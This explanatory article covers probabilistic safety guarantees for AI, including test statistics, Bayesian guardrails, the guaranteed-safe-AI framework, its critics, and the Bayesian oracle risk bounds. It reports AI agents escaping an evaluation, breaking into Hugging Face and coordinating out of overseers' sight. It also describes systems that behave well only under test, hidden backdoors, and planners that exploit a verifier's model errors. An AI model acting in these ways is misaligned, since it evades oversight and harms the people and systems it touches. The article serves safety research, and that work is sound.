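# Probabilistic guarantees for safe AI and whether they can reduce misalignment risk

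## What does it mean to guarantee an AI system's safety, and where does probability come in?

Probabilistic safety guarantees are mathematical results that put an upper limit on the probability that an AI system will cause a specified harm. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass rigorous safety certification before use. Developers of the most capable AI systems instead rely mainly on tests. They probe a system before release, fix the failures they find, and judge from what remains whether to release it. Since about 2023, several research groups have looked for a stronger method, which would calculate the risk from stated assumptions.

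Their main worry is *misalignment*, which means an AI system pursuing outcomes that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on what *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, calls an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended in a technical report that Hindustan Times quotes in *‘Significant loss of control’*.

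The verb "pursue" is shorthand. Training by trial and error produces a system that behaves as if it sought whatever the training rewarded, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). This description doesn't require the system to be conscious. AI systems can also do plenty of harm without being misaligned. A medical system, for example, may recommend the wrong dose because it had too little data. Some guarantees cover only one kind of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a predictor's own misalignment and leaves honest errors and deliberate misuse by people out of scope.

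Someone who calls a system safe may have any of three kinds of assurance in mind:

- **Passing tests.** The developers tried the system on many cases and saw no failure, or none that they did not repair.
- **A proof about a model.** A mathematical description of the system and its surroundings implies that the system never breaks a stated rule.
- **A bound on the probability of harm.** An argument shows that the chance of a yes-or-no harm event, written H, lies below some number, say 1 in 10,000.

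A proof covers every input that the description allows, including inputs that nobody thought to try, but it applies to the real system only insofar as the description is accurate. A probabilistic bound can account for uncertainty about how the world works, but someone has to supply the probabilities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that high confidence in safety requires quantified guarantees like these, and cites civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s in the United States and elsewhere collapsed within the decade; a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is limited because nobody yet has a theory that predicts how neural networks behave as reliably as mechanics predicts how bridges do.

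### What tests can establish

The limits of testing are easy to calculate. Let p be the unknown probability that a single test ends in failure, and suppose that the tests are independent of one another. The chance that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tests.

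Even one harmful action in a million may be too many, because a service whose agents take ten million actions a day would produce about ten harmful ones daily.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. This "probably" is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so the confidence is only 63%. The car would have to drive three million miles without an intervention to reach 95% confidence.

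Designers can sometimes reach a low failure probability with fewer trials by combining safety checks. If two checks each miss one danger in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same danger only one time in a million. A few thousand trials of each check would provide most of the evidence for that figure. But the figure also depends on the misses being independent, which testing each check separately cannot confirm. Two neural networks that learned from similar data may well fail on the same inputs.

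All of this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, and the miles already driven without a failure would then no longer represent real conditions. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. The problem is worse for misalignment, because the system itself may respond to the difference between test and use. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants the law to require testing, since tests do find dangerous behaviour, but he points out that an AI system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. For such a system, three million clean tests, or even three billion, would bound the failure rate only under test conditions.

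His alternative is to estimate the risk of each action when the system proposes it, and to block the action if the estimate is too high. Researchers call this kind of run-time check a *guardrail*. A new action in a new situation has no record of past trials to count, so the estimate has to come from what the available evidence implies about how the world works. Most of these proposals use Bayesian probability to make that estimate.

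### Prior, likelihood and posterior in one example

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers and is about to restart one. The harm event H is an outage. There are two *hypotheses*, meaning complete candidate accounts of how the world produces the data. One is that the servers are sturdy and a restart causes an outage 1% of the time, and the other is that they are fragile and a restart causes an outage 50% of the time.

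The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in. Say it is 90% for sturdy and 10% for fragile. The agent's log then records three restarts, none of which caused an outage. The *likelihood* is the probability of these data under each hypothesis, which is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 for sturdy servers and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 for fragile ones. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis after the data. To calculate it, we multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescale the two results so that they add up to one.

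| | Sturdy | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an outage per restart | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of three clean restarts | 0.970 | 0.125 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.873 | 0.0125 |
| Posterior | 0.986 | 0.014 |

The *posterior predictive* risk of the fourth restart is the average of the risks under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' posterior probabilities. This gives 0.986 × 0.01 + 0.014 × 0.50, or about 1.7%. Before the three clean restarts, the same calculation gave 5.9%. Each further clean restart would roughly halve the odds that the servers are fragile.

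The true risk is either 1% or 50%, and if the servers are fragile, the 1.7% average understates it about thirtyfold. This hardly matters for a server, but it matters a great deal for an action that might kill people. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* therefore proposes considering each hypothesis separately and rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm.

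The real problem is also harder than this example because nobody can learn about catastrophes by risking them, as the agent did with outages. Evidence about catastrophes has to be indirect, so the prior and the range of hypotheses matter much more.

### Chance, ignorance and Knightian uncertainty

The 1.7% combines two sources of risk that a safety engineer should keep separate. Even if everyone knew the servers were sturdy, one restart in a hundred would still go wrong by chance. The rest of the risk comes from not knowing which kind of server this is.

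A 50% forecast of heads can reflect chance, if the coin is fair, or ignorance, if the coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. One toss of the trick coin reveals how every later toss will land, while even after a thousand tosses of the fair coin, the chance of heads on the next is still 50%. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell which kind of coin it describes, but the sensible response depends on that. If the risk is mostly ignorance, it is worth waiting to find out more, whereas if it is chance, the only choice is whether to accept it.

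Collecting more data of the same kind does not always remove ignorance, either. Bengio notes in his account of the cautious scientist that several causal models can fit even infinitely many passive observations equally well. These models may still disagree about what will happen when an agent intervenes, so a system that settles on one of them can be confidently wrong.

The calculation so far has relied on a prior of 90%. The company could justify that number if it had restarted thousands of similar servers. Without that experience, one engineer might put the chance of fragile servers at 1% and another at 50%, with no fact to decide between them. After the same three clean restarts, the first engineer would estimate the risk at 1.1% and the second at 6.6%. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the condition in which no single probability is justified. Ordinary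 ignorance still permits a definite posterior, but under Knightian uncertainty there may be only a range, or no number that deserves trust.

One response is to guard against everything in the range instead of settling on a single number. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something close to this for human behaviour, which is too complicated to model both accurately and intelligibly. Their mathematical description of the surroundings would list a set of ways each person might act, without assigning them probabilities, and the safety check would have to succeed for all of them. The check becomes more cautious as the set grows, and rejects a greater number of harmless actions.

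Bengio's cautious scientist instead keeps a single prior over a very large class of hypotheses. These could be computer programs, with longer programs getting less weight (a program of L bits would get a weight proportional to 2 to the power −L). This produces a definite number for any question, but the number may not be justified, because a program's length depends on the language someone chose to write it in. Enough data will usually outweigh the effect of that choice, but there may never be enough data on rare catastrophes.

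### What "provably safe" can mean

Every guarantee depends on assumptions, whether it is an exact proof or a probability. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not describe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more fundamental concern that a safety proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are accurate within known domains, and that the safety requirement can include staying inside them. That seems a fair answer for physics, but a mathematical description of a hospital or a financial market is much easier to get wrong.

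They also show how to include uncertainty about the description in the result. If a proof covers n steps of operation, and the description goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the proof supports safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37% after a thousand steps, even if the proof is flawless. More generally, they argue that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least exposes those beliefs to inspection, which is true, although the exposed beliefs can still be false.

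Bayesian results also depend on assumptions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, derives upper limits on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, assuming that hypothesis had a prior probability above zero. The safety argument of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues is relative to the posterior, so if the data contain too little information to reveal a hazard, the posterior may not reflect it, and the theorem does not correct for that.

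With this in mind, the phrase "provably safe" can carry at least three meanings, and authors do not always say which one they intend.

A safety guarantee may mean an exact proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) count a system as safe if it provably meets a formal specification. Given the specification and the description, the probability of failure is zero.

A probabilistic guarantee may also mean a bound that itself holds only with some probability. The bounds in the Bayesian oracle paper are of this type, and in general a tighter bound is less likely to hold. The meaning of such a guarantee depends on what is random. In the 3/n calculation, it is the choice of tests. In the 2026 safety argument, it is the training process, and the theorem limits the probability that a training run produces a dangerous predictor.

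A guarantee may also mean a result that holds in the limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, their bound always holds after some number N of observations. The theorem does not give N, so it cannot show whether a given system has seen enough. Other results of this kind require unlimited computing power instead of unlimited data. In his post on guardrails, Bengio regards this as good news because more powerful computers would then tighten the safety bounds. The definition of guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers all three meanings, but in the paper's ranking of checking methods, a guarantee needs more than convergence in the limit to count as strong.

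### From exact proofs to a bound on training

The proposals have moved roughly from proof towards probability. In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro argued that mathematical proof was the only route to AI that people could be sure of controlling. Software would carry a proof of its compliance, and hardware would run only software that had one. They expected AI to make such proofs easy to find.

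In February 2024, Bengio published his cautious-scientist proposal, which replaced certainty about one description of the world with a posterior over many. That May, Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and thirteen others combined the two lines of work under the name *guaranteed safe AI*, with three components: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The Bayesian oracle paper followed in August.

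*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (February 2025), proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own, as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it, and in his statement *Introducing LawZero* he lists deception and self-preservation in existing AI models among his reasons. LawZero launched in June 2025, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its formal safety argument appeared in the summer of 2026. That September, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the work, according to LawZero (2026).

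## How do a world model, a safety specification and a verifier yield a guarantee?

The guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues splits a safety argument into three parts that people can build and check separately. The *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* checks the system against both.

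### What each part takes in and gives out

The paper's formal definition treats the AI system as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns probabilities for what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates that number, or a range that should contain it. The system passes if the result lies within limits that people set beforehand, ideally through public deliberation.

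The world model allows a specification to cover the consequences of an action. Software needs no information about the room to check that a robot's speed command stays below two metres per second. To check that the robot won't hit anyone, the software needs a description of where people are and how the robot moves. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate dangers rather than understate them.

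The AI system proposes an action, a plan or a piece of software, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. Nobody has to understand how the system arrived at its proposal, because a proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones regardless of what produced them. This makes the framework attractive as a defence against misalignment.

### A robot and a forbidden zone

Suppose that a warehouse robot must keep out of a zone where people work. According to the world model, the robot enters the zone with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. The specification allows a risk of at most 10% over 100 steps. The chance that the robot stays out for all 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰, so the verifier calculates the risk as

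1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

This is about 9.5%, and the verifier issues a certificate.

Suppose that the floor is more slippery than the engineers assumed, and the real rate is 0.002 per step. The real risk is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, which is nearly twice the limit. The certificate is still correct that a robot with a rate of 0.001 meets the limit, but it doesn't describe the engineers' robot. The limit holds only for rates up to about 0.00105, so the guarantee fails if the real rate is just over 5% higher than assumed.

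### One world model, a weighted mixture or a set

The engineers would do better to account for their uncertainty about the rate. If they have relevant data, they can use a distribution over world models, which gives each hypothesis a probability. Suppose they give 95% to a rate of 0.001 and 5% to 0.002. The average risk is 0.95 × 9.52% + 0.05 × 18.14%, or about 9.95%, so the robot still passes. But this certificate covers only the average. There is still a 5% chance that the true risk is about 18%, and the engineers may want a specification that limits this chance too.

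If nothing justifies the 95%, the world model can be an unweighted set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*. The verifier then has to account for every distribution in the set, so its result is a range of probabilities.

| World model | Calculated risk over 100 steps | Meets the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A single rate of 0.001 | 9.5% | Yes |
| 95% weight on 0.001, 5% on 0.002 | 9.95% on average | Yes |
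| Either rate, without weights | 9.5% to 18.1% | No |

If the verifier refuses, the engineers can study the floor, slow the robot down or ask for a certificate that covers fewer steps. At the worse rate of 0.002 per step, the risk stays below 10% for 52 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limited deployments of this kind, in which the system shuts down or moves to a safe state unless the verifier approves it for another period. Renewal doesn't reduce the total risk by itself, since two periods of 52 steps at the worse rate add up to a risk of about 19%. It helps only if the engineers learn something between periods, for example by checking where the robot is.

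The cautious certificate also depends on the set containing the true model, and it would not hold if the real rate were 0.003. Bounding the risk when the true model is unknown requires more mathematics.

### How strict each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues assign a level to each way of building a part, based on how much safety it would provide if it worked. Levels can be compared only within the same part, so a level 4 world model and a level 4 verifier don't necessarily provide equal safety.

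| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests from randomly filled templates |
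| 4 | Proven simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
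| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at level 8 or above as giving a strong guarantee. The robot's certificate reaches level 10, since anyone can check the arithmetic, and the boundary of the zone is a level 3 specification. The world model is the weak part, because the proof would look the same whether the figure of 0.001 came from a black-box simulator or from a careful study of the floor.

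Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists do so for epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models will be accurate enough for people, economies or sensitive ecosystems. Alternatives include having language models write *probabilistic programs*, which describe processes that involve chance and can be read and corrected by experts, or training neural networks to sample from the posterior over possible world models. People may not be able to understand the most accurate model, but designers can mix levels of rigor within one system, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

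Some of the rewards that trial-and-error training maximises can rise without limit, whereas the framework permits only specifications that a system could satisfy completely, after which optimising further gains nothing. A specification can also describe a whole system whose parts are hard to describe formally. Nobody can state formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but it's much easier to state that a car must not hit anything. Harm in general is much harder to define than a collision or a zone boundary.

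The verifier needs a proof, which can take specialists a great deal of work to find, even for simple properties of software. Checking a proof is much easier and takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore let an AI system they don't trust search for proofs, as long as they trust the checker. One proposal is to train such a system only on mathematics and computer science, and to allow it only to add proved facts to a library.

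### Why the authors want more than tests and interpretability

Dalrymple and colleagues see several problems with testing. Confirming a small failure rate takes an enormous number of trials. Someone could plant a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The use of powerful AI is also likely to create new situations, so the researchers think designers should assume that conditions will change after the tests. Developers have to pay for thorough testing of each new system, while they could reuse a world model and a specification.

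*Interpretability* research examines the inner workings of neural networks to find out what they compute. The authors accept it as a possible second route to guarantees, in which researchers would extract a readable policy from the network and prove its safety directly, without a separate world model. The authors suspect this would often be harder, because a good policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than any policy that plays chess well.

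Chess is a favourable example, though, because its rules are complete and known. No comparable set of rules describes a hospital, and a policy for scheduling its operating theatres could be much simpler than the patients and staff it affects. Dalrymple and colleagues call the choice between the two routes an empirical question for each domain.

### The case against guarantees about the physical world

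In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such guarantees won't extend to the most important threats, at least in the near term. Dickson starts from the record of *formal verification*, the established branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of software and hardware designs.

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the software would not fail because of bugs in its code. The guarantee didn't cover the physical descent, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Self-driving cars have attracted heavy investment and put lives at risk, yet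 no company sells one with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson reasons that such a proof would be so valuable that someone would have produced it if it were feasible.

He sees the models as the main obstacle. One example is a machine that synthesises DNA and must refuse any sequence that could harm people. The verifier would need a simulation of a new virus and a human body over several years to predict precisely what the virus would do. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A chatbot that must never misinform anyone is even harder to model, because its designers can't know who will read an answer and so don't know whose mind to simulate.

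A simulation also needs a starting point, which can be hard to measure. Google scientists needed several years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about one-millionth of a human brain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Dickson's complaint that they offer no solution is a little unfair. In the same footnote they propose inferring such facts from data, with conservative allowances for uncertainty, though they don't explain there how to do it.

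The last difficulty Dickson raises is confirming that a proof applies to the machine actually deployed. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser could check every line of a proof about it and still not know whether the machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. A chatbot's user can verify even less, because she can't inspect the computer running it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would be worth little without continuous physical inspection, which he doesn't expect the leading AI companies to accept.

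Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer that developers list the threats that concern them and ask directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. This objection is weaker against this framework, because the gate can check a finished plan or program without analysing the network that wrote it. It is stronger when the network has to react to events as they happen, because the verifier must then either analyse the network or check each action as fast as the network produces it.

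### How far the replies reach

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, responds to both sets of objections, mainly by arguing that a world model can be accurate without being exact. If a model implies that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and it does, the model was right even though it didn't specify the exact temperature. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that the range of outcomes it allows always includes the real one.

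This largely answers the objection about initial conditions in cases like the robot's, because the engineers only need an upper limit on how slippery the floor can get, not the friction of every tile. But unless biologists can rule out the worst outcomes of a new virus, the only sound range includes mass death, and the verifier would have to block every unfamiliar sequence. One commenter on Ammann's post ridicules the idea that sound approximations can be anything but vacuous, meaning true but too broad to be useful. Engineers rely on upper limits all the time, so the commenter's view is too strong as a general claim, but it may well be right about biology.

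Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this rough model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann concedes that the model has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a simplified model can be useful, not that it can be sound.

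Her second line of defence is a *run-time monitor*, which compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. The same commenter objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That seems mistaken, because every certificate depends on a world model, and the monitor tests that model. A monitor that only counted entries into the zone would usually detect nothing, because a robot with a true rate of 0.002 has an 82% chance of completing its 100 steps without entering. The monitor would need evidence that accumulates at every step, such as how far the wheels slip.

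The cautious controller also has to be able to take over, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that, over the next few steps, the system will stay in conditions from which the cautious controller can still make it safe. This is a good answer to Dickson's remark that guarantees may cover only short periods, provided that there is a safe state to return to, as there is when a car can pull over. An agent that has published instructions for a weapon has no such state, because it can't take them back.

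Dickson's claim that most advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of 0% is less well supported. In a comment on his essay, Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can contain probabilities, as the robot's 10% limit does. The framework does allow this, but Tegmark and Omohundro, whom Dickson also criticises, did ask for exact proofs.

Proponents can also limit their claims to narrower tasks, and the dispute about DNA depends on which task they mean. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences without simulating a human body, but it would miss any that nobody had listed. The same authors also describe an AI agent that verifies, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Dickson's objection seems decisive against that agent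 for now. It applies equally to another of their examples, an agent that designs geoengineering schemes and verifies that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems.

People are probably the hardest thing to model. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. For a pedestrian, a set of possible behaviours works reasonably well because nobody can run faster than a certain speed, but no comparable limit applies to what someone might do after reading a persuasive message. A set broad enough to be sound would include terrible reactions, so the verifier would block nearly every message. Designers could avoid this by restricting the system's output to fixed phrases or engineering drawings, but then it would not be a general-purpose assistant.

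Both sides expect AI to help with proofs, but they disagree about how much it will help with models. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably make proofs easier to find, but doubted that it would help as much with models and measurements, on which human experts had already spent millions of hours. He expected major help there only from AI far beyond human ability, which he thought would come too late. Ammann thinks AI tools could soon extend formal modelling to much more complex physical systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded attempts to build the framework.

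Better proof search would not help with the warehouse robot, because the arithmetic was never in doubt. An AI system that wrote better world models would help, but someone would still have to take measurements to tell an accurate model from a plausible one. They would also need to be more suspicious of the model than usual if the system that wrote it might be misaligned.

The objection about deployment has only a partial answer. Dalrymple and colleagues, following Tegmark and Omohundro, propose hardware that erases its secret cryptographic keys if it detects tampering. If a machine could still prove it held its key, a distant user would have some evidence that nobody had altered it. The user would still have to trust whoever built the machine and installed the key. The paper also cites nuclear treaties as agreements that rivals could sign because each could verify the other's conduct. But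 on-site inspectors have done much of that verification, which tends to support Dickson's point.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if a system can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system's predictions might come from a neural network that nobody can interpret, which would make it a level 1 world model. A dangerous system also needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to limit the risk of every plan it approves.

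A capable planner that searches for a plan the verifier will approve tends to find plans whose risk the world model underestimates. The figure of 0.001 might be a good average for the robot's usual routes but far too low for a shortcut that the planner picked because the model wrongly rated it as safe.

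## How can the risk of an action be bounded when the true model of the world is unknown?

One defence against a planner that exploits the errors of a single world model is to keep many hypotheses and approve an action only if it is safe enough under every plausible one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worked out what such a rule can guarantee in a paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. The paper assumes a Bayesian *oracle*, an imagined system that returns exact posteriors, and derives upper limits on an action's true risk that don't depend on knowing which hypothesis is true.

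The results also rely on *realizability*, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. They take the definition of harm as given.

### From a committee to a formula

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the available data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of an action's risk gives each an equal vote, which works well if the majority agrees with the member who is right. But suppose that nine of ten members put the risk at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, a tenfold underestimate if the tenth member is right. The committee can protect itself by acting on the highest estimate, because the correct one can't be higher.

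Real hypotheses don't fit the data equally well, and a large enough committee will have a member who expects disaster from everything. The search for the highest estimate therefore has to take plausibility into account, which is what the posterior measures. The rules below use this notation:

- τ is a hypothesis, and τ₀ is the true one.
- x is the proposed action together with its circumstances.
- π(τ) is the prior probability of τ.
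- w(τ) is the posterior probability of τ, given the data so far.
- r(τ) is the probability that x leads to the harm event H if τ is true.

In the simplest case, each observation records a state of the world, an action, and the state that followed. A hypothesis τ gives a probability for each possible next state, and r(τ) is the total probability of the harmful ones. The aim is to find an upper bound on r(τ₀).

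### Independent observations

Suppose an agent runs a water-treatment plant and proposes to flush a pipe. H is contamination of the drinking water, and the managers will accept up to a 5% risk of it. Three hypotheses remain plausible given the data.

| Hypothesis | Posterior w | Risk r | w × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A seal has worn out | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
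| The plant's drawings are wrong | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The posterior predictive risk is the sum of the last column, 0.0349, or about 3.5%. A guardrail that used this average would approve the flush.

The paper's first rule, Proposition 3.3, finds the hypothesis τ′ with the largest product of posterior and risk. It then uses r(τ′) as the risk estimate, without multiplying it by the posterior. Here τ′ is the hypothesis that the drawings are wrong, so the estimate is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the flush.

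Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.). It guarantees that r(τ₀) ≤ r(τ′) always holds after some number N of observations.

The proof begins with a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. If there are countably many hypotheses, no two of them assign the same probabilities to the observations, and the true one has a positive prior, then its posterior tends to 1 as the data accumulate. (This happens with probability 1, so the exceptions are infinitely unlucky data.) From some point on, the true hypothesis must have the highest posterior. After that point,

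w(τ₀) × r(τ′) ≥ w(τ′) × r(τ′) ≥ w(τ₀) × r(τ₀)

The first inequality holds because no hypothesis has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by w(τ₀) gives r(τ′) ≥ r(τ₀).

Before that point, raising the risk under one hypothesis can lower the rule's overall estimate. Suppose an engineer raises the risk under the worn-seal hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.30. Its product becomes 0.024, which is now the largest, so the guardrail's estimate of the flush's risk falls from 0.90 to 0.30, even though the risk has not fallen under any hypothesis. If the drawings really are wrong, 0.30 is a serious underestimate.

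The theorem can't give a value for N, because how quickly the true hypothesis becomes more probable than its rivals depends on how much they differ from it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the hypothesis that it is biased starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. If that hypothesis gives heads a 90% chance, about nine tosses are enough to bring the odds to even. This takes about 23,000 tosses if the chance is 51%, and about 2.3 million if it is 50.1%. A broad class of hypotheses will contain rivals that are even closer to the truth. N also depends on luck, because a misleading run of data can make a rival the more probable hypothesis again. Even when one hypothesis dominates, the managers can't infer that they have seen enough data, because it may be a rival that will become less probable than the true hypothesis only after more observations.

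The i.i.d. assumption also fits agents poorly, because an agent's observations depend on its actions, which change as it learns. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and treat this result as a template for better ones. Another limitation is that the result requires hypotheses to make different predictions about observations. Two hypotheses about the plant might predict the same sensor readings but differ on whether the water is poisonous, and no amount of sensor data would show which is right.

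### The truth rarely loses much ground

Without i.i.d. data, the posterior probability of the true model may never approach 1. The paper's second result depends on the weaker fact that this posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below the model's prior.

This is easy to check for the agent that restarts servers. Its prior gave a 90% probability that the servers are sturdy and fail on 1% of restarts, and a 10% probability that they are fragile and fail on 50%. If the servers are fragile, the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.10, whose reciprocal is 10.

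- If the next restart is clean, the posterior for "fragile" falls to 0.0531, and its reciprocal rises to 18.82.
- If the restart causes an outage, the posterior rises to 0.847, and its reciprocal falls to 1.18.

Since the servers are fragile, each outcome has a 50% chance. The expected reciprocal is (18.82 + 1.18) / 2, which is exactly 10 again.

This happens with any hypotheses. Write p(z) for the probability that the true hypothesis gives to an outcome z, and m(z) for the average probability that all the hypotheses give to it, weighted by their current posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the truth by p(z)/m(z), so it multiplies the reciprocal, W, by m(z)/p(z). Outcomes really occur with probability p(z), so the expected value of the new reciprocal is

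W × Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

The sum covers every outcome that is possible under the true hypothesis. It is less than 1 only if some rival hypotheses assign probability to outcomes that are impossible under the true one. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value.

Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Suppose an investor buys at the starting price and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times that. If the price got that high more than one time in 20, the plan would make money on average, which contradicts the assumption. So the probability of the price ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The general result is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that a supermartingale that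 is never negative ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

The reciprocal of the posterior starts at 1/π(τ₀). Applying Ville's inequality to it gives Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

w(τ₀) ≥ δ × π(τ₀) at every time

In the server example with δ = 0.1, if the servers are fragile, the chance that the posterior for "fragile" ever drops below 1% is at most 10%. The actual chance is about 6%, and nearly all of it comes from cases where the first four restarts are clean.

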